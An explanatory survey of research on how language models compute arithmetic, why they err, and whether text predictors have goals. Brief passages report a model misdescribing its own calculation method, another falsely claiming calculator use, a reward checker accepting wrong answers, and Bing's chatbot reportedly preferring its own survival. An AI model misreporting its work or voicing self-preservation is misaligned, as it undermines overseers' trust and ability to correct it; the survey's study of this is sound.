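In their 2023 study, Feng, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on bracketed expressions, equations and two other problems. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60 per cent. Models trained on written working learned to solve the problems and could handle inputs longer than those they had trained on. This pattern fits the theory, but the theorem rules out direct answers only for sufficiently long inputs. At the lengths tested, training might have failed to find weights that would have let a model answer directly.

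*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* also proves that, when the chain of thought is limited, random training has zero probability of producing weights that work for inputs of unlimited length. A trained model could still be right at every length anyone uses, but by Mohsenvand's theorem, tests alone could not establish that it is right at every possible length.

There is direct evidence that training can be the obstacle to learning multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found that a transformer that failed to learn multiplication under ordinary training succeeded when they added a training signal for the running sum.

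## What happens inside a model when it adds

One forward pass is enough for addition in principle, but neither theory nor the pattern of wrong answers shows how a trained model does it. Researchers can look for the method directly by running a model on their own machines and recording every number it computes. They found that the models they have examined combine partial results, such as a rough estimate of the total and an exact last digit. They found neither a store of remembered sums nor the method taught in school.

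### Reading an activation and changing it

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce as they process an input. A probe, like the classifiers that Wen and colleagues trained to detect carries, can show that the activations contain a piece of information. But the network may not use that information, and if it doesn't, changing the information won't change the network's answer.

An intervention changes an activation and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the answer changes, the activation helped to cause it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, took activations from one problem, such as 21 + 17, and inserted them into another, such as 226 − 68. They measured the effect of each part of the network as

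E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Here r is the answer to the original problem, r′ is the answer to the other problem, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the change. Suppose a change lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The two terms are then 4 and 2, and the effect is 3. If changing a part leaves both probabilities the same, its effect is zero.

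Reading a model's activations and intervening on them can lead to different conclusions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a set of ten components from Llama-3-8B that are active when the model adds three numbers. Two of them are attention heads with a strong readable signal, but interventions show that they are redundant. Someone who only read the activations could easily have counted them as part of the calculation.

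### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only on certain inputs, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt.

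On "calc: 36+59=", the main features formed two pathways.

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Neither pathway carries a 1, and neither needs to, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is close enough to select 95. If the estimate had been 88, the result would have been 85, the same answer a person gets by forgetting to carry.

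The substitute is an imperfect copy, so these pathways were only a hypothesis about the real model. Anthropic's researchers tested it by suppressing features. Suppressing those for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the account doesn't predict every result.

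The model also used the features for 6 + 9 in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The features were active as the model predicted that the period would end at minute 45. They were also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This change should have had little effect if the model had memorized the citation.

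When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process. A chatbot's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another case, in which the model wrote that it had used a calculator when the trace indicated a guess.

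The team also found signs that the model plans ahead when writing rhymed verse. However, only about a quarter of the prompts it tried gave satisfying insight. The published cases are the successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Neurons with partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in which each number is a single token. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the second half of the network computes the answer. By a measure based on the correct token's score, these parts account for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it gets right.

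About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation. Most respond to a simple property of the problem. One, for example, is most active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. The team matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

The answer comes from many neurons, each of which slightly boosts some of the possible results. In a made-up example, 226 − 68, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, another results from 130 to 165, and a third results ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three boosts.

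To test whether the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. Other rules still favoured the right answer, which partly explains why accuracy did not fall to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero.

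Nikankin and colleagues also compared how these neurons responded to 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong matched more of the neurons' rules, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This small sample suggests that the errors came from rules that were too weak or unreliable rather than from missing ones, which is evidence against the common claim that a model gets a sum wrong when it can't match it to a learned pattern.

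### Numbers as sums of waves

Many of these rules apply at regular intervals. Every second number is even, and every tenth number ends in 8. A wave that peaks every two or ten numbers can represent such a rule, while a much longer wave can represent a number's approximate size.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found such waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After being fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260, the model got 99.7 per cent of the test problems right. Between layers 20 and 30, its provisional answer was often within ten of the right one but rarely exact. A model that retrieved a stored sum would be more likely to go straight to the answer.

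Their main example is 15 + 93 = 108. A simplified version uses four waves of equal height, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and gives each candidate answer n the score

S(n) = Σ cos(2π(n − 108) / T)

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 109 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 110 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
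| 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The next most likely answer is 118, because the three faster waves have the same values there as at 108. When a model that works this way makes a mistake, it should often be off by exactly ten. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of ten, as were all the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An answer that is ten too low looks like a forgotten carry, even if the model never calculated a carry.

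Besides attention, each layer of GPT-2-XL has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The researchers then removed either the slow or the fast waves from the model. The table gives its accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

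The MLP layers mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly supply its last digit. Without low-frequency waves in the MLP layers, the model typically got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without high-frequency waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than six.

The model had already developed these waves during pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums alone, it developed no fast waves and scored 94.4 per cent. The smaller GPT-2 scored only 54 per cent when it learned from scratch, but 100 per cent when it started with the number representations of a pre-trained model. However, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition can develop waves too, depending on how the software divides numbers into tokens.

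### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves into one geometric description. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of sums right when adding numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number a by nine values: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. As the hands turn, the value of a also increases along a straight line, so successive numbers form a helix.

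To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36°. In 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On a dial with 100 positions, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Their sum is 342°, the position of 95.

The ten-position dial is useful even alongside the hundred-position one, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart and a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The gaps on the ten-position dial are ten times as wide, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because they protect against such errors, since preliminary results suggested that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added along a straight line.

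Researchers tested this description by replacing GPT-J's real activations for a number with the nearest point on the helix. The replacement recovered about 86 per cent of the effect that the real activations had on the correct answer's score. For multiplication by 1.5 it recovered only about two thirds, so the helix explains addition better than some other operations.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 create the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the network uses an identity such as

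cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they could not isolate this calculation. The account is therefore least complete at the step where the addition takes place. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

### Lookup table, algorithm or something between

These studies partly describe the same thing in different terms. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with a period of two, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 resembles part of a slow wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons for the last digit, the tens digit and evenness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the first two match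 types of features that Anthropic found in Claude.

The researchers disagree about what to call the result. Nikankin and colleagues call it a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorisation and an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the rotation of helices a genuine algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes a similar view of the addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, arguing that each of its parallel parts is ambiguous alone but that together they determine the answer.

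The evidence suggests that models do short sums using something between a lookup table and an algorithm. Like people, they memorise some facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. They combine these facts with other properties of the numbers to answer a whole range of sums, so they do more than match each sum to similar training examples. The method would be exact within that range if every part were precise, but the parts are noisy and sometimes fail to respond when they should.

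Nearly all these experiments used sums whose answer fits into one token. For longer numbers, a model that splits its answer into several tokens also has to account for carries between them. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, which adds one digit at a time, was less reliable when a sum involved such carries.

Small networks trained for arithmetic can develop separate parts for carrying. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition. Some of its attention heads specialised in adding a column and others in applying the carry, but each used only three adjacent digits, too few to handle a long chain of carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that forms an explicit carry when there is a space before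 each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large models lack an explicit carry because their training data never required one.

Wave-like number representations are common in other models too. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik et al., 2025) used probes to read numbers from every layer of six models, and probes designed for waves worked consistently well. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) found one exception, OLMo 2 32B. It also found that imprecise waves explained some of the arithmetic errors in other models, and that correcting the waves improved accuracy.

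But the waves that a probe can read may account for only part of how a model adds. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), interventions on the most wave-like directions in a model's activations recovered 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23 per cent in the newer Gemma 4 12B. The helix may therefore describe older models better than current ones.

None of these studies examines a leading model of 2026, or a reasoning model working through a long sum. Such a model might use a similar method for each column and keep track of the carries in the text it writes, but this is a guess.

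### Signs of error inside the model

Some of a model's errors are detectable in its activations before it writes the answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on three-digit addition. Even when the model's answer was wrong, the probes could accurately read both that answer and the correct one. Another set of probes predicted with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether the model would be right.

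The probes also worked on written steps in word problems that required only addition. Sun and colleagues used them to select steps for the model to redo, which improved its accuracy while changing few correct answers. The probes are therefore useful as an external check, but this doesn't show that the model uses the warning signs. A probe that decodes the correct answer may also be doing part of the calculation, since the activations contain information about the numbers being added.

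In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) investigated why models miss simple errors in worked solutions. All the models they tested could predict the correct result of the equation in each prompt, but had difficulty detecting when the written result was wrong. The researchers found that the circuits that compute a result are largely separate from those that check a solution. The checking happens in the middle layers, before the result of the calculation is fully available.

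Instead, the models seem to check whether the numbers in a solution agree with each other. If a solution contains 5 + 8 = 16 and then gives 16 as the final answer, the models can easily miss the error because the two numbers match. When the researchers connected the two processes, the models became significantly better at detecting these errors. This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe would be that the separation causes the problem.

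### Why models guess

When Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku as a bare text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked which sport Batkin plays, the fine-tuned assistant said it could find no definitive record of him. Training can therefore reduce guessing, at least about unfamiliar people.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training produces some false statements for statistical reasons, because a model can't always distinguish them from true ones. It argues that these false statements persist because most tests reward guessing, like an exam that gives no points for a blank answer and deducts none for a wrong one.

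Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

With no penalty, c is zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, answering is worthwhile only if p is above 50 per cent. With a penalty of three points, p must be above 75 per cent.

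Arithmetic tests usually have no such penalty. Mohsenvand's comparison, for example, counted only the exact integer, so a response that the model couldn't add two 1,000-digit numbers would have scored no better than a made-up answer. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the most influential existing tests are scored, arguing that adding separate tests for false statements would not be enough while the main leaderboards still penalise uncertainty.

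## Experiments that remove the errors

Researchers can test an explanation of arithmetic errors by changing one thing about a model and checking whether the errors disappear. If a network can't learn to multiply until its training includes a running total, the missing total probably contributed to the failure. But a change can also remove errors by compensating for a different cause. Most of the controlled experiments use small transformers trained almost entirely on arithmetic, so their results apply only indirectly to large chatbots.

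### Why a small network fails at four-digit products

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It answered without writing out intermediate steps and got only about 1 per cent right, even on the problems it had trained on. Going through the data 60 times instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers did no better.

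The difficulty lies in how many pieces each digit of a product depends on. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Column k of the answer collects the single-digit products whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

The digit in that column, cₖ, and the carry to the next column, rₖ, are then

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

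rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, and the carry into the units column is zero. The table works through 12 × 34.

| Column k | Products sₖ | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 408. When both factors have four digits, column 3 adds four products and a carry that depends on six more.

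The network quickly learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later learned the third from the right. It never reliably learned the four digits in between. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, although only 1 per cent of its whole answers were correct.

The first digit is probably easy because the leading digits of the two factors nearly determine it, which isn't true of the middle digits. Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters don't improve it. This probably happens because partial progress hardly improves the answer once the remainder is taken. A network that finds three of the four products in column 3 will usually still write the wrong digit, so training does little to reinforce what it has found.

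### Learning from steps that disappear

A network with the same design as the failed one learned to multiply when its training began with written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360 (408), where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30, and 408 is the running total. On each pass through the data, the researchers cut eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. The trained network then answered directly, as the failed one had, and got all 1,000 test problems right.

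Both networks had the same architecture, and ordinary training failed to find weights that this architecture allows. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* therefore wrongly attributes the failure to the lack of "an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information". Its claim that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication is also out of date, as GPT-5.5's direct answers show.

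Bai and colleagues then looked for where the successful network stores its intermediate results. In the first layer, each attention head typically attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the products it needs from those earlier positions. The hundreds digit, for example, requires a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The first layer stores information about a₂b₀ at the position of b₀ in the question, and information about the other two products at the position of b₂.

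These attention patterns only show where the network looks. A further training experiment is better evidence that the intermediate results matter. Bai and colleagues used the running sum, the quantity in the "Total" column of the table:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

Its last digit is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry. They attached a simple readout to the second layer's attention heads and trained it to predict this number, with the combined penalty

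L = L_text + λ × average of (z − ĉ)²

where L_text is the usual next-token penalty, z is the readout's prediction and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this signal, the two-layer network learned four-digit multiplication without ever seeing written steps. The paper's introduction calls the accuracy perfect, but its section on the experiment gives 99 per cent, as does UChicago News.

The running sum was a hint specific to multiplication, and the researchers had to know how to multiply to calculate it. The experiment shows that this network could learn to multiply with the right guidance, but it doesn't provide a general way for networks to learn unfamiliar procedures.

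### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the explanation behind these experiments. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning each digit of the answer depends on digits scattered across the text. Wei argues that these digits are far apart because the problem is written as a line of symbols. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

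Wei multiplied each digit of one binary number by each digit of another and arranged the products in a grid, with aᵢ × bⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the rest to the next row as a carry, so every cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. In 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the totals for the three places are 1, 2 and 1. Carrying turns them into 1001, or 9.

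A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then got every test problem right, with factors of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,233 decimal digits each. At that length it applied the rule 4,106 times.

Wei's network generalised remarkably well to longer numbers, but it had an easier task than Bai's. Software calculated all the single-digit products in advance and put them in the right places for it, and training supplied the correct result of every step. Bai's network had to find the products itself, and ordinary training gave it only the answer. Wei's network could also repeat its step as often as the length required, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. So the experiment supports the view that the failed transformer lacked intermediate results where it could easily use them. The experiment covers only binary numbers, and Wei acknowledges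 that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding.

Wei tested five other networks on the same grids, including a transformer with 6,625 parameters, and all of them failed on grids larger than those in training. Wei reports that all five had learned the single step perfectly and made errors only when repeating it. It is hard to see how two of them could have learned the step, because one processes each cell in isolation and the other receives no information about where the cells are, so neither should be able to tell which values come from a cell's neighbours.

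### Reversed digits, padding and easy examples

A less drastic change is to write the answer backwards. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a network with 10.6 million parameters on sums such as 128 + 367 = 594, with the answer, 495, reversed. The first digit the network writes then depends only on the units, and each later digit can use the digits already written. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy with reversed answers but never did with ordinary sums.

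Reversing the digits alone can't fix multiplication, since Bai's network failed even though it wrote its numbers with the units first. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) compared reversal with padding, which adds zeros so that all factors have the same length and each place value always appears at the same point in the text. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 300,000 products with factors of one to five digits. The table shows how often it gave the right answer directly.

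| Format | Four-digit factors | Five-digit factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed answer | 28% | 2% |
| Padding | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

A network of the same size, with both changes and trained on factors of up to 15 digits, was almost perfect up to 12 digits and scored 84 per cent when both factors had 15. Extending the training to 20 digits gave poor results on large numbers, though the team had not tuned the training for that length.

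The mix of problems also affects accuracy. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reversed answers, extra layers and a larger share of easy problems, in which one factor is a single digit, on five-digit multiplication. Reversal alone and easy problems alone left accuracy at zero, and extra layers alone raised it only to 1.6 per cent. Extra layers with reversal gave 8.7 per cent, extra layers with easy problems 64.9 per cent, and all three together 99.9 per cent.

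This may explain why 12 layers didn't help in Bai's experiment. That network trained only on four-digit factors, so it had few easy problems to learn the basic steps from. A network that Qiu's team trained to multiply by a single digit first learned the products without carries, then the carries, and last the cases where an incoming carry produces another one.

Putting spaces between digits can greatly improve accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, a six-layer network trained on a million products of four-digit numbers got 1 per cent right without spaces. With spaces, three training runs reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent. This network wrote its answers in the usual order, without written steps or a running-sum signal, so ordinary training can get well past the point where Bai's network stopped improving. Most of the remaining errors were off by one in the middle digits.

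The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a free position in which to prepare the next digit. Without it, a single position has to represent one digit and predict the next. But spaces also allow more computation and may help the network line up the digits, and the study doesn't separate these effects. The researchers also trained the network without spaces only once.

Researchers also don't fully understand why reversal helps. It seems to let a network work from right to left, as people do. But in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learning to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit learned from both ends of the answer at once.

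### Labels for place value

A transformer needs some information about the order of its tokens. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that without this information, a one-layer transformer must begin its answers to two questions with the same token if the questions contain the same tokens in a different order. For example, it would start its answers to 12 + 34 and 21 + 43 with the same digit, although the sums are 46 and 64.

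Standard position labels count from the start of the text, so they don't directly show which digits are units and which are tens. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) reported that small transformers with the original type of position label didn't learn addition effectively. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced "Abacus" labels, which give each digit's place within its own number so that the model can match units with units and tens with tens. With these labels, transformers trained on numbers of at most 20 digits could add numbers with 100 or more digits.

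To make this possible, the researchers started the labels at a random value in each training example, so the model trained on high labels even though the numbers were short. It still can't handle labels beyond the training range, but the researchers can widen that range.

This is strong evidence that poor alignment of digits limits addition of long numbers. Once the networks could tell which digits belonged together, they could learn to add a column from short sums and do the same in much longer ones. Without such help, networks often do well only at the lengths they trained on. Lee and colleagues found that a network did poorly at a length left out of its training. Shen and colleagues trained a network on additions of up to ten digits, written out in steps. Given longer numbers, it skipped some digits and still wrote only ten steps.

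### Written steps of the right size

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, taught models to write out their working in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer. The team fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters to add numbers of one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Every model failed completely on these longer sums without a scratchpad, but accuracy rose steadily with model size when the models used one.

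A scratchpad gives a model more computation and a place to store results. Nye and colleagues suggest that it may also reduce the build-up of small errors. A model's activations might represent a carry slightly imprecisely, but once the model writes a 1, the next pass reads an exact 1. But the scratchpad preserves a wrong digit just as exactly, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scratchpads don't check whether one step follows from another.

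Writing out the steps can help a model even without further training. Nye and colleagues gave a model with 137 billion parameters four solved examples and asked it to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8 per cent right when answering directly and 20.1 per cent when the examples included the working. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised this approach in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting. Lee and colleagues note that just telling a model to think step by step is often enough. Prompting doesn't change the parameters, so the model must already have been able to do the individual steps.

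Each step has to be small enough for the model to carry out. Kasliwal (2026) shows this in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, using a network about as small as Lee's. The original scratchpad for division made the network guess large parts of the answer. Kasliwal replaced it with school long division, one digit at a time, and reorganised the training problems. Accuracy rose from 4 to 56 per cent on a test of 25 problems. In a larger test, the network got 86.7 per cent right when dividing by one-digit numbers but only 9.4 per cent when dividing by two-digit numbers.

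The multiplication scratchpad still contained a step that was too large. For 983 × 43, the network correctly worked out the six partial products (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but it then had to add them all at once and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal proposes adding them in pairs but didn't test this.

The scratchpad did not produce length generalisation either. The network added two- and three-digit numbers with 93 per cent accuracy but got none of 486 four-digit sums right. This may be partly because the software splits four-digit numbers into tokens irregularly. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

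### Rewards for correct answers

Someone has to design the steps in a scratchpad. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids this because the model generates its own steps and its reward depends only on the final answer. Arithmetic suits this method because a program can check any answer with little computation.

The model has to succeed occasionally for the method to start working. If each attempt at a problem has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts earns a reward is

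1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 15 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt is 30 per cent, that figure rises to more than 99 per cent. Easy problems and prior training on written steps can raise the chance per attempt enough for the model to improve from there.

Rewarding a model for its final answer also reinforces faulty working that happens to end in the right number. Bai and colleagues cite research in which feedback on every step led to fewer reasoning errors on grade-school word problems than feedback on the answer alone.

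In large models, the effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. GPT-4 failed on an unfamiliar formula, while o1-preview handled it about as well as a familiar one. We would expect this if reinforcement learning had strengthened a general procedure. But o1-preview also writes much more before it answers and differs from GPT-4 in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much reinforcement learning contributed.

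### Calculators and code

Giving a model a calculator provides little information about why the network makes errors, because the calculator does the arithmetic instead. Bai and colleagues warn that some commercial models may multiply correctly because they use tools, so a chatbot's right answer is weak evidence about what the network itself can do.

The errors that remain come from failing to call the tool, requesting the wrong calculation or miscopying the result, so more accurate arithmetic wouldn't reduce them. They also add up over several calls. Mohsenvand measured success rates for a small trained model of 99 per cent for calling the tool and 93 per cent for writing the right calculation. If those rates applied independently to the same problems, the right calculation would reach the tool about 92 per cent of the time. For a problem that needs three such calls, all three calculations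 would reach it correctly about 78 per cent of the time.

### What the repairs imply about the cause

Small networks learned four-digit multiplication with temporary written steps, with a running-sum signal, or with padded numbers and reversed answers, and they came fairly close with spaces alone. No single missing feature therefore explains the failures, but these changes all make it easier for a network to find, store or learn the intermediate results that the next digit depends on. Number format and position labels help it find the right digits, training signals help it learn which results to store, and written steps give it room to store them.

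The repairs are also evidence against the idea that pattern matching itself makes the errors unavoidable, because the repaired transformers still learn from examples and predict the next token. Shen's network trained on 300,000 problems and was almost perfect on pairs of 12-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10²³ such pairs, so it can't have relied on stored answers. But most of the repaired networks did badly on numbers longer than those in training, or weren't tested on them. Lee and colleagues conclude that their networks had gone beyond memorisation without learning a flexible algorithm, and this seems true of most of the others too.

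A model that has learned one operation may also lose it when later trained on others. After the network had learned to divide by a single digit, Kasliwal went back to training it on addition and subtraction. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose to 99 per cent, while accuracy on single-digit division fell from 86.7 per cent to zero. Large models have far more room for separate skills, but they also learn arithmetic alongside everything else.

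The experiments don't explain why the leading models improved so much. For example, GPT-5.2 got only a third of four-digit products right without written steps, while GPT-5.5 got nearly all of them. The improvement could have come from more layers, more practice problems, better handling of digits or reinforcement learning. To find out which, researchers would have to train models of that size, changing one of these at a time.

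## Whether a text predictor can have goals or intentions

A lack of goals is a poor explanation for a chatbot's wrong sums, though critics often give it. The changes that taught small networks to multiply did not give them goals. "It has no goals" is a fairly good description of a network that has only learned to continue text. It is less accurate after training with rewards, which can produce systems that keep working toward a result when circumstances change.

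### Three meanings of "goal"

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to tutor children in arithmetic and rewards it whenever a checking program accepts its answer. People might use the word "goal" for any of three things.

| Meaning | In the arithmetic tutor | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective: the quantity that training improves | Answers that the checking program accepts | The developer's training code |
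| Acquired goal: a state that the trained system steers toward | Correct answers, accepted answers, or nothing at all | Its behaviour when circumstances change |
| Portrayed goal: what a character in its text wants | Wanting the child to understand fractions | The character's words |

A chatbot that steers toward correct answers behaves exactly like one that steers toward answers the checking program accepts, except when the program accepts a wrong answer. So we can't tell from the training objective which goal, if any, a model has acquired. Saba's description of LLMs as "statistical predictors" without desires relies on that objective, but a network might predict text about people with plans partly by planning.

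It is just as risky to infer that a model has acquired a goal because it portrays a character with that goal. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Those words show what the character wanted, but a novelist could have written them without sharing the character's goal.

### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a text predictor can't have intentions. They define meaning as a relation

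M ⊆ E × I

between expressions E and communicative intents I, the purposes for which people use those expressions. To understand someone is to work out the intent i from the expression e. A model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents, so they conclude that it has no way to learn the relation.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that, and A will take the reply as meaningful. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the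 octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to larger models. It describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". It argues that readers supply the coherence themselves, because they are used to text that someone wrote for a purpose. This is a good reason not to treat fluent text as evidence of intent.

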